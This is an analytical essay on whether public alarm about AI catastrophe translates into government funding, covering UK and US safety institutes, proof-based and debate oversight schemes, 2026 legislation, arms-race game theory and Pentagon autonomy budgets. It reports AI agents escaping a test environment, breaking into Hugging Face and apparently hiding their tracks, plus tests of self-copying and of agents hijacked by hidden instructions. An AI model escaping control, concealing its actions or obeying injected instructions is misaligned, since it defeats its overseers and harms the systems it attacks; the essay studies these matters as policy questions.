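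Under Hogarth, the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce and hired researchers to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. In November the UK government put the taskforce "on a permanent footing" as the new AI Safety Institute, according to its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

Alarm therefore helps explain how the £100 million was spent, though not why the fund existed. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, turned a fund that began largely as industrial policy into a testing laboratory, and he cited the risk of extinction when he did so. That meets the test for documented influence. Fear was not his only reason, since he also wanted Britain to lead the diplomacy of AI and had met the heads of the leading AI companies in May.

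The launch coincided with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) spoke of giving people "the peace of mind that we will keep them safe". This is one of the few places in this history where a decision-maker mentions the public's feelings, whereas the letters, plans and statement record what experts feared.

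### The American institute and its imitators

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, on the eve of her appearance at Bletchley and two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Before signing it, Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

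The evidence that the film influenced Biden is thinner than the evidence that *WarGames* influenced Reagan. Biden's staff had called in the heads of AI companies in May, two months before the film opened, and Reed said that Biden had also seen faked images of himself and learned how AI can clone a voice. There is no record of Biden asking officials a question that led to the institute, as Reagan's question led to a directive. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute in fiscal 2024, about a tenth of what Britain had announced for its taskforce.

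Japan opened a similar institute in February 2024, and Canada opened one that November with C$50 million over five years. Both governments had attended Bletchley, and imitation or diplomacy explains the timing better than a surge of fear in either country. Canada's C$50 million was a small part of a C$2.4 billion package, mostly for computing power.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The National Science Foundation published the solicitation for its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared. It planned to award up to $20 million over two years, part of it from Open Philanthropy. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote that month that the call had taken a year of negotiation. If so, the talks began before ChatGPT's release, and the programme did not originate as a response to it.

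The solicitation invited proposals for systems that stay safe in extreme events and for ways to detect when a system behaves abnormally. For example, researchers might take a delivery robot whose steering software was trained on dry streets and add a monitor that detects when the camera images no longer resemble the training data. They would then measure how often the monitor stops the robot before it makes a mistake in snow, and how often it stops the robot unnecessarily. Dietterich's 2015 grant was for much the same problem. Engineers had studied versions of it for years, so the similarity doesn't prove that one led to the other.

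The role of people worried about extreme risks in creating government research programmes is well documented, because one of their main donors helped fund the programmes. Public alarm had little to do with the programmes' creation.

### Safeguarded AI

The British programme with the most ambitious technical goal is Safeguarded AI, for which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, had previously worked at Bostrom's institute. He proposed that people could use a very capable AI system without having to trust it if the system had to prove its work was safe before anyone used it.

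In the original design, the proof depends on a model of the world, a specification and a verifier. Suppose an electricity company wants an AI system to design software for balancing the grid.

1. Engineers write the model of the world. It describes mathematically how demand varies, how often power stations fail, and what happens to the grid when they do. It uses probabilities, since nobody can predict each failure.
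2. They write the specification, which states what must not happen. In Britain, for instance, the frequency of the current should stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz.
3. The AI system designs the balancing software, by whatever method it likes, and submits a proof along with it.
4. The verifier, a much simpler program that people can inspect, checks the proof. If the proof fails, nobody installs the software.

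The proof has to show that

$$\Pr(\text{the grid ever becomes unsafe}\mid \text{world model, software}) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a risk that people have chosen in advance, say 1 in 500.

To prove this, the AI system can supply a danger score $V$ for every state the grid could be in. The score must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must never rise on average from one moment to the next. If the grid starts with a score of 0.002, it can become unsafe in at most 1 run in 500, because a higher chance of reaching 1 would pull the average score above 0.002.

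Take a state with a score of 0.002. The software's next action leads to a blackout, which scores 1, once in 2,000 times, and otherwise to a calmer state that scores 0.001. The average next score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2000}\times 1 + \tfrac{1999}{2000}\times 0.001 \approx 0.0015,$$

which is below 0.002, so this step passes. The verifier has to establish the same thing for every safe state. Finding a suitable score may take a great deal of intelligence, but checking one takes much less, and this difference is what makes the scheme attractive.

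A deceptive system cannot get a false claim past a sound verifier, but Arkin's governor would have approved an attack if the rest of the robot had mislabelled the target.

The weakness is now in the model and the specification. If the engineers forgot that hackers can switch off a power station, the grid can still fail even if the proof is perfect, much as Arkin's robot would bomb near a mosque missing from its map. A partial remedy is to compare the model with real measurements while the software runs, and switch to a simpler backup system when the two differ.

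The approach is plausible for electricity grids, whose physics engineers know well. It is much harder to see how anyone would write a model of the world for an AI system that advises millions of people, or a specification for not manipulating them. Supporters can reply that proven tools for grids and factories would be valuable anyway, and would give people much of the benefit of advanced AI without releasing it unrestricted. This is a good argument for the research, but it depends on companies choosing the restricted version when a less restricted one is for sale.

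The link to expert warnings is strong. Dalrymple had worked on the problem for years because of them, and ARIA gives its programme directors wide discretion, so a single official could turn the argument about loss of control into a call for research proposals. Nothing suggests that ARIA was responding to voters.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from partners including the Canadian institute, Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined and the fund had grown to about £27 million. UK AISI had also announced a first round of 60 projects in eight countries and plans for a second round that summer. The project sought research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control, which makes it the closest of these programmes to the original warning.

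One of its questions is how people can reward a system for correct answers when they can't tell which answers are correct. Bostrom's institute had recommended research on this problem, known as scalable oversight, to the White House nine years earlier. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, proposed a method called debate in 2018, when he was at OpenAI.

Suppose an AI system claims that a dam is safe and gives an argument of 1,024 steps. An engineer has time to check one step. The system divides its argument into two halves, each with its own conclusion, and a second AI system chooses the half it considers wrong. They repeat this with the chosen half. After ten rounds a single step remains, and the engineer checks it. If the step is sound, the first system wins; otherwise the second wins. If both play well, a false argument loses, so training both systems to win should teach them to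 be honest.

The second system may correctly judge the dam unsafe without being able to identify the wrong step. If it has to guess, it finds the single bad step about once in 1,024 attempts, and the first system learns that long, confusing arguments work. A project could look for rules that remove this advantage. In 2025 Irving and colleagues proposed a version in which the second system estimates how likely each part is to be true, and they proved that honest arguments win under certain assumptions. Other researchers would then have to test whether real models satisfy those assumptions.

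The institute created in response to the alarm of 2023 had hired people like Irving who already wanted to do this research. That explains the project's launch better than public alarm at the time does, because the politics had turned against the word "safety" by the time the project opened.

### From "safety" to "security" and "standards"

The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Three days earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Ministers said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech, and they created a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse.

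The institute continued its research on loss of control. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, which tests whether AI systems have the skills to copy themselves to other computers without permission, and in July it launched the Alignment Project. The new name changed very little for people worried about superintelligence, but it gave researchers who study discrimination more reason to complain.

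The American change was more substantial. In March 2025, Wired reported that new agreements for the US institute's outside partners had dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and included a request for work on reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. It is now called CAISSI.

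Its published tests changed accordingly. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for dangerous skills in biology and hacking. The renamed centre's main publication of 2025 compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on performance, cost, security and how often they repeated Chinese government claims. It still included a test relevant to controlling AI, which measured whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow the hidden instructions.

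## Does more public fear bring more public money?

According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the renamed American centre for fiscal 2026. Its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, had the same ceiling for fiscal 2024. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked a real company and staff at a leading AI company warned of extinction. By September, nearly three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac's pollsters that they were concerned about human survival. If fear brings money, the centre's budget should have started to rise, but in November it was still $10 million a year.

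The table below shows government research funding alongside public fear at the time. The last column matters because governments announce and propose more than they spend. For instance, after Congress authorises a sum, it still has to appropriate the money.

| Date | Country | Alarm at the time | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | US | ChatGPT is three months old | Up to $20 million over two years for research on safe learning systems, part of it private | Announced |
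| April 2023 | Britain | Open letter asks for a six-month pause | £100 million for a taskforce, later UK AISI | Announced |
| Fiscal 2024 | US | Extinction statement, Bletchley summit | Up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute | Appropriated |
| July 2025 | Britain | Ministers have dropped the word "safety" | £15 million for the Alignment Project, about £27 million by February 2026, with outside partners | Announced |
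| Fiscal 2026 | US | Washington has dropped the word too | Up to $10 million for the renamed centre | Appropriated |
| Fiscal 2027 | US | Before the attack of July 2026 | About $4.0 billion for the National Science Foundation, less than half of its 2026 money | Requested |
| 4 June 2026 | US | New AI model with unusual hacking skills | $100 million a year for the centre, for three years | Draft authorisation |
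| 25 June 2026 | US | The same | $20 million a year for the centre, for six years | Authorisation passed by one committee |
| November 2026 | US | Hugging Face attack, calls for a slower pace | $10 million a year for the centre | Current budget |
| November 2026 | Britain | The same | About $80 million a year for UK AISI | Current budget |

Public fear and government funding did not rise and fall together in either country. Britain announced its £100 million five weeks before the extinction statement, and the Alignment Project's funding nearly doubled after politicians had turned against talk of safety. In the United States, the proposals grew in 2026 but the appropriation did not.

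Two countries over four years are too few to estimate how much money a given amount of fear brings, and too much else changed, including the US presidency in 2025. No pollster asked the same question at every date, so the table uses events to mark public alarm, and these may not match how afraid people were. The comparison is evidence against the claim that great public alarm reliably produces money within a few months, though a slower effect is still possible. Fear may also have protected the $10 million from an administration that wanted to cut the National Science Foundation by more than half.

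### The summer of 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Sanger and Volz write in the New York Times article *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that the agents appeared to conspire to hide their tracks. More than 1,300 computer scientists then called for the industry to slow down and the government to step in. Their letter deliberately echoed Albert Einstein's to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons.

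Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in the second week of September. He wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, Business Standard reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking for AI development to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and xAI and the chair of Google DeepMind agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

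On 10 September a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, and explained that he worried about losing to China. Four days later he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, called Coxon's warnings a media operation designed to frighten the public.

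Sanger and Volz contrast this with the months after 11 September 2001, when Vice President Dick Cheney held that the government had to act even on a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. Hubinger's figure is ten times higher. But Cheney was reacting to an enemy that had just killed almost 3,000 people, while the agents in the Hugging Face attack killed nobody. Cheney also believed in the danger and had the power to act on it.

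Congress was slow to notice the alarm. Lawmakers and aides told Sanger and Volz that until that September week, many members had thought about AI mainly because voters disliked data centres. That complaint gives legislators no particular reason to fund tests of whether AI systems accept shutdown.

### Ten million dollars, and eighty

The government's own testing centre was poorly prepared to respond. In April 2026 the centre, which is part of the Commerce Department and is now called CAISSI, hired a director, and the government fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has been running both. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, at the White House's request. In August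 members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its results on the safety of AI systems.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others told the AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. At least one company in the industry, OpenAI, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

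The AP puts the centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, which makes UK AISI's budget about $80 million. The gap is far wider relative to national output. In round figures, the American economy produces $30 trillion a year and the British economy $4 trillion, so for every million dollars of output the two institutes receive, in dollars,

$$\text{CAISSI: } \frac{10\ \text{million}}{30\ \text{trillion}}\times 1\ \text{million} \approx 0.33 \qquad \text{UK AISI: } \frac{80\ \text{million}}{4\ \text{trillion}}\times 1\ \text{million} = 20$$

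Relative to economic output, Britain spends about 60 times as much on UK AISI as the United States spends on its centre. Even if the American centre received $100 million a year, more than UK AISI gets, its funding would be about $3.33 per million dollars of output, a sixth of the British rate.

The ratio covers only two institutes, though, and leaves out other government spending on AI safety. UK AISI runs a grant programme and does a good deal of research itself, while in the United States much of that work happens at DARPA, the National Science Foundation and elsewhere. But the ratio is a fair guide to how many people each government can assign to examine a new model.

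### What stands between alarm and an appropriation

The president matters most in whether fear leads to funding. In 1998 a novel and a group of experts alarmed President Clinton about germ weapons, and within months he had new money for stockpiles. In 2026 experts gave warnings about AI that were at least as alarming, but the president was unmoved. Former colleagues told Sanger and Volz that some officials wanted to do more about AI safety but were reluctant to cross him. "There is a fear of getting ahead of the president," said Michael Garcia, who worked on policy at the federal cybersecurity agency until June. He added that after technology executives telephoned the president about policies they disliked, officials changed or dropped them.

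Even a president willing to spend more would have had to wait, because fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, less than three weeks after Amodei's essay. The budget request for fiscal 2028, due in early 2027, is the first that officials could write with the Hugging Face attack in mind.

Congress can add money faster than that if it wants to, but the House had only one working week left before its election break. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards. Johnson had already said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Senators also left without advancing a broad AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

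Congress also has no single committee that handles AI legislation. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered research, cybersecurity, schools, jobs and safety rules, so as one bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They split it into 11 bills to avoid that. None had reached the House floor by 17 September, and Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December.

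The election did not remove this obstacle. Democrats won both chambers, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has not ruled out a special panel on AI. But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. More than two dozen House members have instead formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has no power to appropriate money but plans to help write bills and advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions.

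Voluntary agreements let a government respond to alarm without spending much. An executive order of 2 June invited AI companies to submit new models for a 30-day safety review but excluded open models, which anyone can download and adapt. In September Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The AP reports that his administration has not said how it will monitor them. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

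The June order creates work for the government because somebody has to review the models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's measures since April amount to a licensing system, although the order disclaims any intention to create one. If that is right, the United States is trying to license some of the world's most complicated products with hardly any examiners. In August, senators told the administration that a rigorous review process would need a law to support it (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

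Secrecy is a less obvious obstacle. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that the White House was developing secret safety measures with AI companies, and that lawmakers had attacked its approach as "ad-hoc". Some results are kept secret for good reason, since a report on how a model hacks a company could help someone repeat the attack. But a legislator who can't see what the centre found with $10 million will struggle to argue that it needs $100 million. Secrecy also limits what the table can show, because intelligence agencies may be paying for tests under classified budgets.

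### What did move

The clearest link between alarm and proposed funding in 2026 began in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had breakthrough hacking abilities. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Trahan wrote that the announcement led her to support a bill with Obernolte. Their 4 June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2029, as reported in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

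Here a legislator named the event that worried her and then proposed money. But she was worried about hacking, not extinction, and Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner for a bill that would override state AI laws. The amount had also shrunk by the time the House Science Committee voted on the centre three weeks later, when the bill authorised only $20 million a year.

The committee approved that bill unanimously. Its chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to restore the $100 million, but withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. This happened about two weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Two months after the attack, the bill had still not reached the floor.

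The White House's main addition was a new body called the Super Intelligence Force, after Trump's preferred term for AI. The president has also asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The companies would pay those auditors, so an order prompted by alarm could increase safety spending that doesn't appear in any public budget.

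Most of the proposals in Congress would also tell companies what to do.

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Bill to put the testing centre into law | Authorise $20 million a year and rename the centre again | Approved by the House Science Committee on 25 June; not on the House floor by mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act | Require safety plans, incident reports and outside audits | Introduced 23 July; Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November, without Obernolte |
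| AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to be able to shut down advanced systems | Introduced 23 July |
| Ban on superintelligence | Prohibit developing or deploying it | Announced 3 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have NIST write guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents | Announced 9 September |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | Make the Pentagon's large AI contractors report incidents and worrying behaviour | Proposed in the Senate by 8 October |
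| SAFE AI Act | Put government evaluators inside AI companies and set binding safety standards | Outline 19 November; discussion draft 2 December |
| MONITOR Act | Require government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Unveiled by Senator Adam Schiff in the week to 4 December |

These proposals show the influence of the summer's events. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, complaining that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". The fear of losing control has also entered the legal definitions. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists loss of control as a "critical safety incident", along with a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

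Regulation can create a need for research, even though it doesn't itself fund any. Hashim and colleagues, who consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills, say it would let the centre limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. To enforce that limit, the centre would need a reliable way to measure capabilities, including those of models that companies use only internally. It would also need enough skilled evaluators to place some in every leading company. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which leaves time to hire people if Congress provides the money.

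A law can also create duties but neglect the office that must carry them out. The FRONTIER Act would give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, and a post on the forum LessWrong, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, criticizes it for this neglect. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists the government's own expertise among seven areas that need work. A research agency could already solicit proposals in two of the others, technologies for verifying international AI agreements and technologies that help society recover from disruption.

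The June package did include some help for research. The House Science Committee voted 29–0 to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers and students access to computing power and data. Obernolte argued that without it, only large companies might be able to do advanced AI research. He also said researchers would use it to develop "safe and trustworthy AI", but the bill would be just as useful for research unrelated to safety, such as designing a better translation program.

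In California, State Senator Josh Becker wants AI companies to fund safety research. His bill would make large developers devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish the figure and let outsiders verify it, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). Becker speaks of existential risk and compares AI to boarding an aeroplane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Of the year's proposals, his comes closest to turning fear of extinction directly into money for safety research, though the money would be private. Companies would have an incentive to relabel existing work as safety research, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on who decides what counts.

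The Democrats' victory improves the prospects of the federal bills, but Trump can still veto them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire with the old Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

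## Does the same fear also pay for the race to build the machines?

A warning that AI could overpower humanity is also a claim that AI will be extraordinarily powerful, and a government may take the power seriously but discount the danger. It may conclude that if a machine could decide a war, a rival must not get it first. President Trump reasoned roughly this way when he answered the question about extinction by talking about China. Warnings meant to slow AI development could therefore encourage governments to fund speeding it up.

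### Why two states race when both would rather not

Suppose that states A and B each choose whether to race for advanced AI or hold back. The following payoffs are invented, but they show how the problem works. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 1. If both race, they end up level but poorer, with 5 each. Racing can also cause a disaster that costs each state 20, and each state that races adds 5 percentage points to the chance of it, so every racer costs both states 1 point on average. After subtracting that cost, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

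| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (7 instead of 6) or races (3 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 3, although each would get 6 if both held back. This can happen even if neither government is reckless or wants a war.

A different belief about the danger changes the result. Let $p$ be the chance of disaster that each racing state adds. Racing against a state that holds back pays only if

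$$8-20p>6, \quad\text{so}\quad p<0.10,$$

and racing against a state that is also racing pays only if

$$5-40p>1-20p, \quad\text{so}\quad p<0.20.$$

Below 10 per cent, both governments race. Between 10 and 20 per cent, each holds back if it expects the other to, and races if it doesn't. Above 20 per cent, each holds back whatever the other does. So fear of the machines produces restraint in this game, but both governments need to share it. If A believes the figure is 15 per cent and B believes it is 5, B will race, and A will reluctantly join in.

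But a warning about superintelligence usually raises the perceived stakes of the race as well as its perceived danger. Suppose it convinces both governments that the winner would permanently dominate the loser, so that racing alone is worth 12 and falling behind is worth −3. The two thresholds then rise to 30 and 40 per cent, so a government that raises its estimate of the danger from 5 to 15 per cent will still race.

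Verification can help even if nobody's beliefs change. In the original table, suppose A promises to hold back but races in secret, and B has a chance $v$ of finding out early enough to race too. A gets 7 if it escapes detection and 3 if it doesn't, so cheating doesn't pay when

$$7(1-v)+3v<6, \quad\text{so}\quad v>\tfrac14.$$

With the higher stakes, undetected cheating is worth 11, and inspectors need more than a five-in-eight chance of catching it. Satellites can find a large data centre fairly easily, but they can't show what its computers are doing.

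In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can trade safety for speed, and found that the danger can rise when teams know how far along everyone is. Inspectors who confirm that a rival has stopped are still useful, but reporting which team is ahead may increase the danger.

### Japan's computers and DARPA's reply

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers. They were supposed to run many logical inferences in parallel, draw on large stores of knowledge, and eventually converse in ordinary language. Japanese firms were already beating American ones in cars and memory chips, so the plan caused alarm. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI pioneer at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book in 1983 warning that the United States could lose its lead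 in computing. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million in public and private money.

DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, planned at $600 million for its first five years. It promised the Army a vehicle that drove itself, Air Force pilots an electronic assistant, and the Navy a system to help manage battles around an aircraft carrier. According to the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, DARPA's Robert Kahn already wanted a big push in computing, and alarm about Japan made it easier to sell. The idea seems to have come before the alarm, as it did with the asteroid search.

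Japan spent roughly $400 million. By 1992 it had working parallel machines, but hardly anyone wanted to buy them because ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper. The ministry offered the software for free. The United States spent about $1 billion over the decade. DARPA's vehicle followed test roads near Denver, mostly at walking or cycling speed, before the agency gave up on it in the late 1980s. Some of the money was useful, since it paid for new parallel computers and for vision research at Carnegie Mellon University that contributed to self-driving cars. But the United States had outspent a rival that was never close to building the machines the Americans feared, though nobody could have known that in 1983.

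Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, formed in California in 1981 over the danger of nuclear war, objected at the time. Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman set out its case in 1984. They argued that programmers can prepare a system only for situations they foresee, that war consists largely of situations nobody foresaw, and that calling the software intelligent would encourage officers to trust it anyway. They pointed to DARPA's own plan, which predicted that in defence against nuclear missiles "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems". Faster weapons leave people less time to decide, which becomes the reason to automate more decisions, and the other side then does the same.

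That last objection describes the race game fairly well. The group was wrong that the initiative would soon put such machines in command, but mostly because the technology failed.

### A "Manhattan Project" and a committee

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in November 2024 that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It proposed multiyear contracts for AI and data-centre companies and high priority for their supplies, but named no sum. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the report contained very little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to AGI, and the recommendation makes much less sense if China isn't racing.

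The original Manhattan Project is also an awkward precedent, because it shows that a programme begun as a race can continue after its rival is no longer a threat. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but very few others did.

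Some people who fear superintelligence oppose the idea for a different reason. Dan Hendrycks, whose centre published the 2023 extinction statement, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The paper argues that an American crash programme would invite China to sabotage it or start its own.

The defence act for fiscal 2026 took a much cheaper step by requiring an AI Futures Steering Committee, through which senior Pentagon officials are to set policy on advanced AI. This is one of nearly two dozen AI provisions counted by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, many of them meant to speed up the military's use of AI. The committee's remit covers rivals' progress towards AGI and how people could override such systems, so it addresses both the fear of losing the race and the fear of losing control. The committee doesn't fund research, though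 its conclusions could influence later budget requests.

### The danger of calling it a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. People who feel insecure are bad at the open, patient discussion that safety requires, and the talk may persuade a rival to start racing. Once a race starts, developers have a reason to skimp on safety, and the risk of armed conflict rises. Winning could also be dangerous, because it would give one group enormous power over everyone else. They wanted researchers to present AI as a shared project and to challenge claims about a race.

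The game shows how words alone could do this. When each state puts the danger at between 10 and 20 per cent, it holds back only as long as it expects the other to. A few speeches about winning could change what both governments expect. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not measure the effect of race language on any budget, and Strategic Computing is only partial evidence of such an effect, since Kahn had his own reasons.

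### Is falling behind a safety risk?

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an influential case for staying ahead in the AI race. The strongest form of the argument assumes that the pessimists are entirely right about the danger. If a careful state stops and a careless one continues, the careless one still builds the dangerous system. A state with a year's lead can use six months of it to test a model or fix a fault, while a state level with its rival can't spare a week. Safety researchers also need access to the most capable models, because the failures they worry about may not appear in weaker ones. A rival has little reason to sign a treaty with a country it has already overtaken. And if AI gave a dictatorship a decisive advantage, which it used to make its rule permanent and worldwide, that would itself be an existential catastrophe.

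Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, warned of a more immediate danger at a Senate hearing in May 2026. According to The Cipher Brief, he said Chinese developers copy American models for a fraction of the price and remove the safeguards, leaving tools that could help with cyber, biological or chemical weapons. He put the American lead at six to 12 months.

I find the argument about the lead persuasive, but it justifies a lead only if somebody uses it to work on safety. A government that describes every delay as a gift to China will find that hard to do. Michael's complaint about copying also weakens his case. If China can cheaply copy whatever American companies build, building faster gives China better models to copy, and stronger security at the companies would protect the lead better than speed. The argument for a lead is strongest if China would race regardless,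 which the commission failed to show in 2024. It also concerns the most capable AI models and has little to do with cheap drones, where much of the Pentagon's money was supposed to go.

### What the $55 billion would buy

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). For fiscal 2027 the administration requested about $54.6 billion, some 240 times as much. Only $1 billion of this was in the ordinary budget. The other $53.6 billion was mandatory funding, which Congress would have to provide in a law separate from the annual spending bills.

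On paper, all of the $53.6 billion is research. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new secondary name, puts the whole sum in the account for research, development, test and evaluation. But the same document gives a breakdown that looks quite different:

| Stated use | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.85 |
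| Defence against other people's drones | 14.40 |
| Logistics, such as leased sites and containers | 13.53 |
| Software and controls that let autonomous systems work together | 4.50 |
| Personnel, training and exercises | 4.32 |

Only the $4.5 billion for software and controls, about 8 per cent of the total, is clearly for research and development on autonomy. The counter-drone and logistics money may include some more of this research. The department calls the request a "multi-year investment", so it would not spend all the money in 2027.

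Comparing the full $55 billion with the $10 million for the government's AI testing centre would therefore be misleading. The $4.5 billion is still 450 times the centre's budget, but it has only been requested, while the centre has received its money. For fiscal 2026, the group received about 23 times as much as the centre. That is a large gap, though other agencies also fund safety research, and some of the group's software money would go to testing.

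The administration was less generous to ordinary military science. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) shows that basic research, the category that funded the Navy's grant for moral robots, would fall from $2.40 billion to $2.14 billion, and applied research from $7.94 billion to $6.09 billion. A race to field weapons can evidently coincide with cuts to the research that later weapons and safety methods depend on.

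### What Congress did with the request

Congress had approved almost none of it by late November 2026. In their defence policy bills, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee backed the ordinary budget's $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The Senate version would also restrict the group's funds and the defence secretary's travel money until the Pentagon delivered reports required by earlier laws. House appropriators included the same $1 billion in a spending bill that passed their committee 34–27, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*.

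Senate appropriators were more generous. A bill they released in November would give the group an "additional" $3 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The total would be $4 billion if that is on top of the original $1 billion, and $3 billion if not. Either figure is less than a tenth of the request but more than 13 times the group's 2026 funding.

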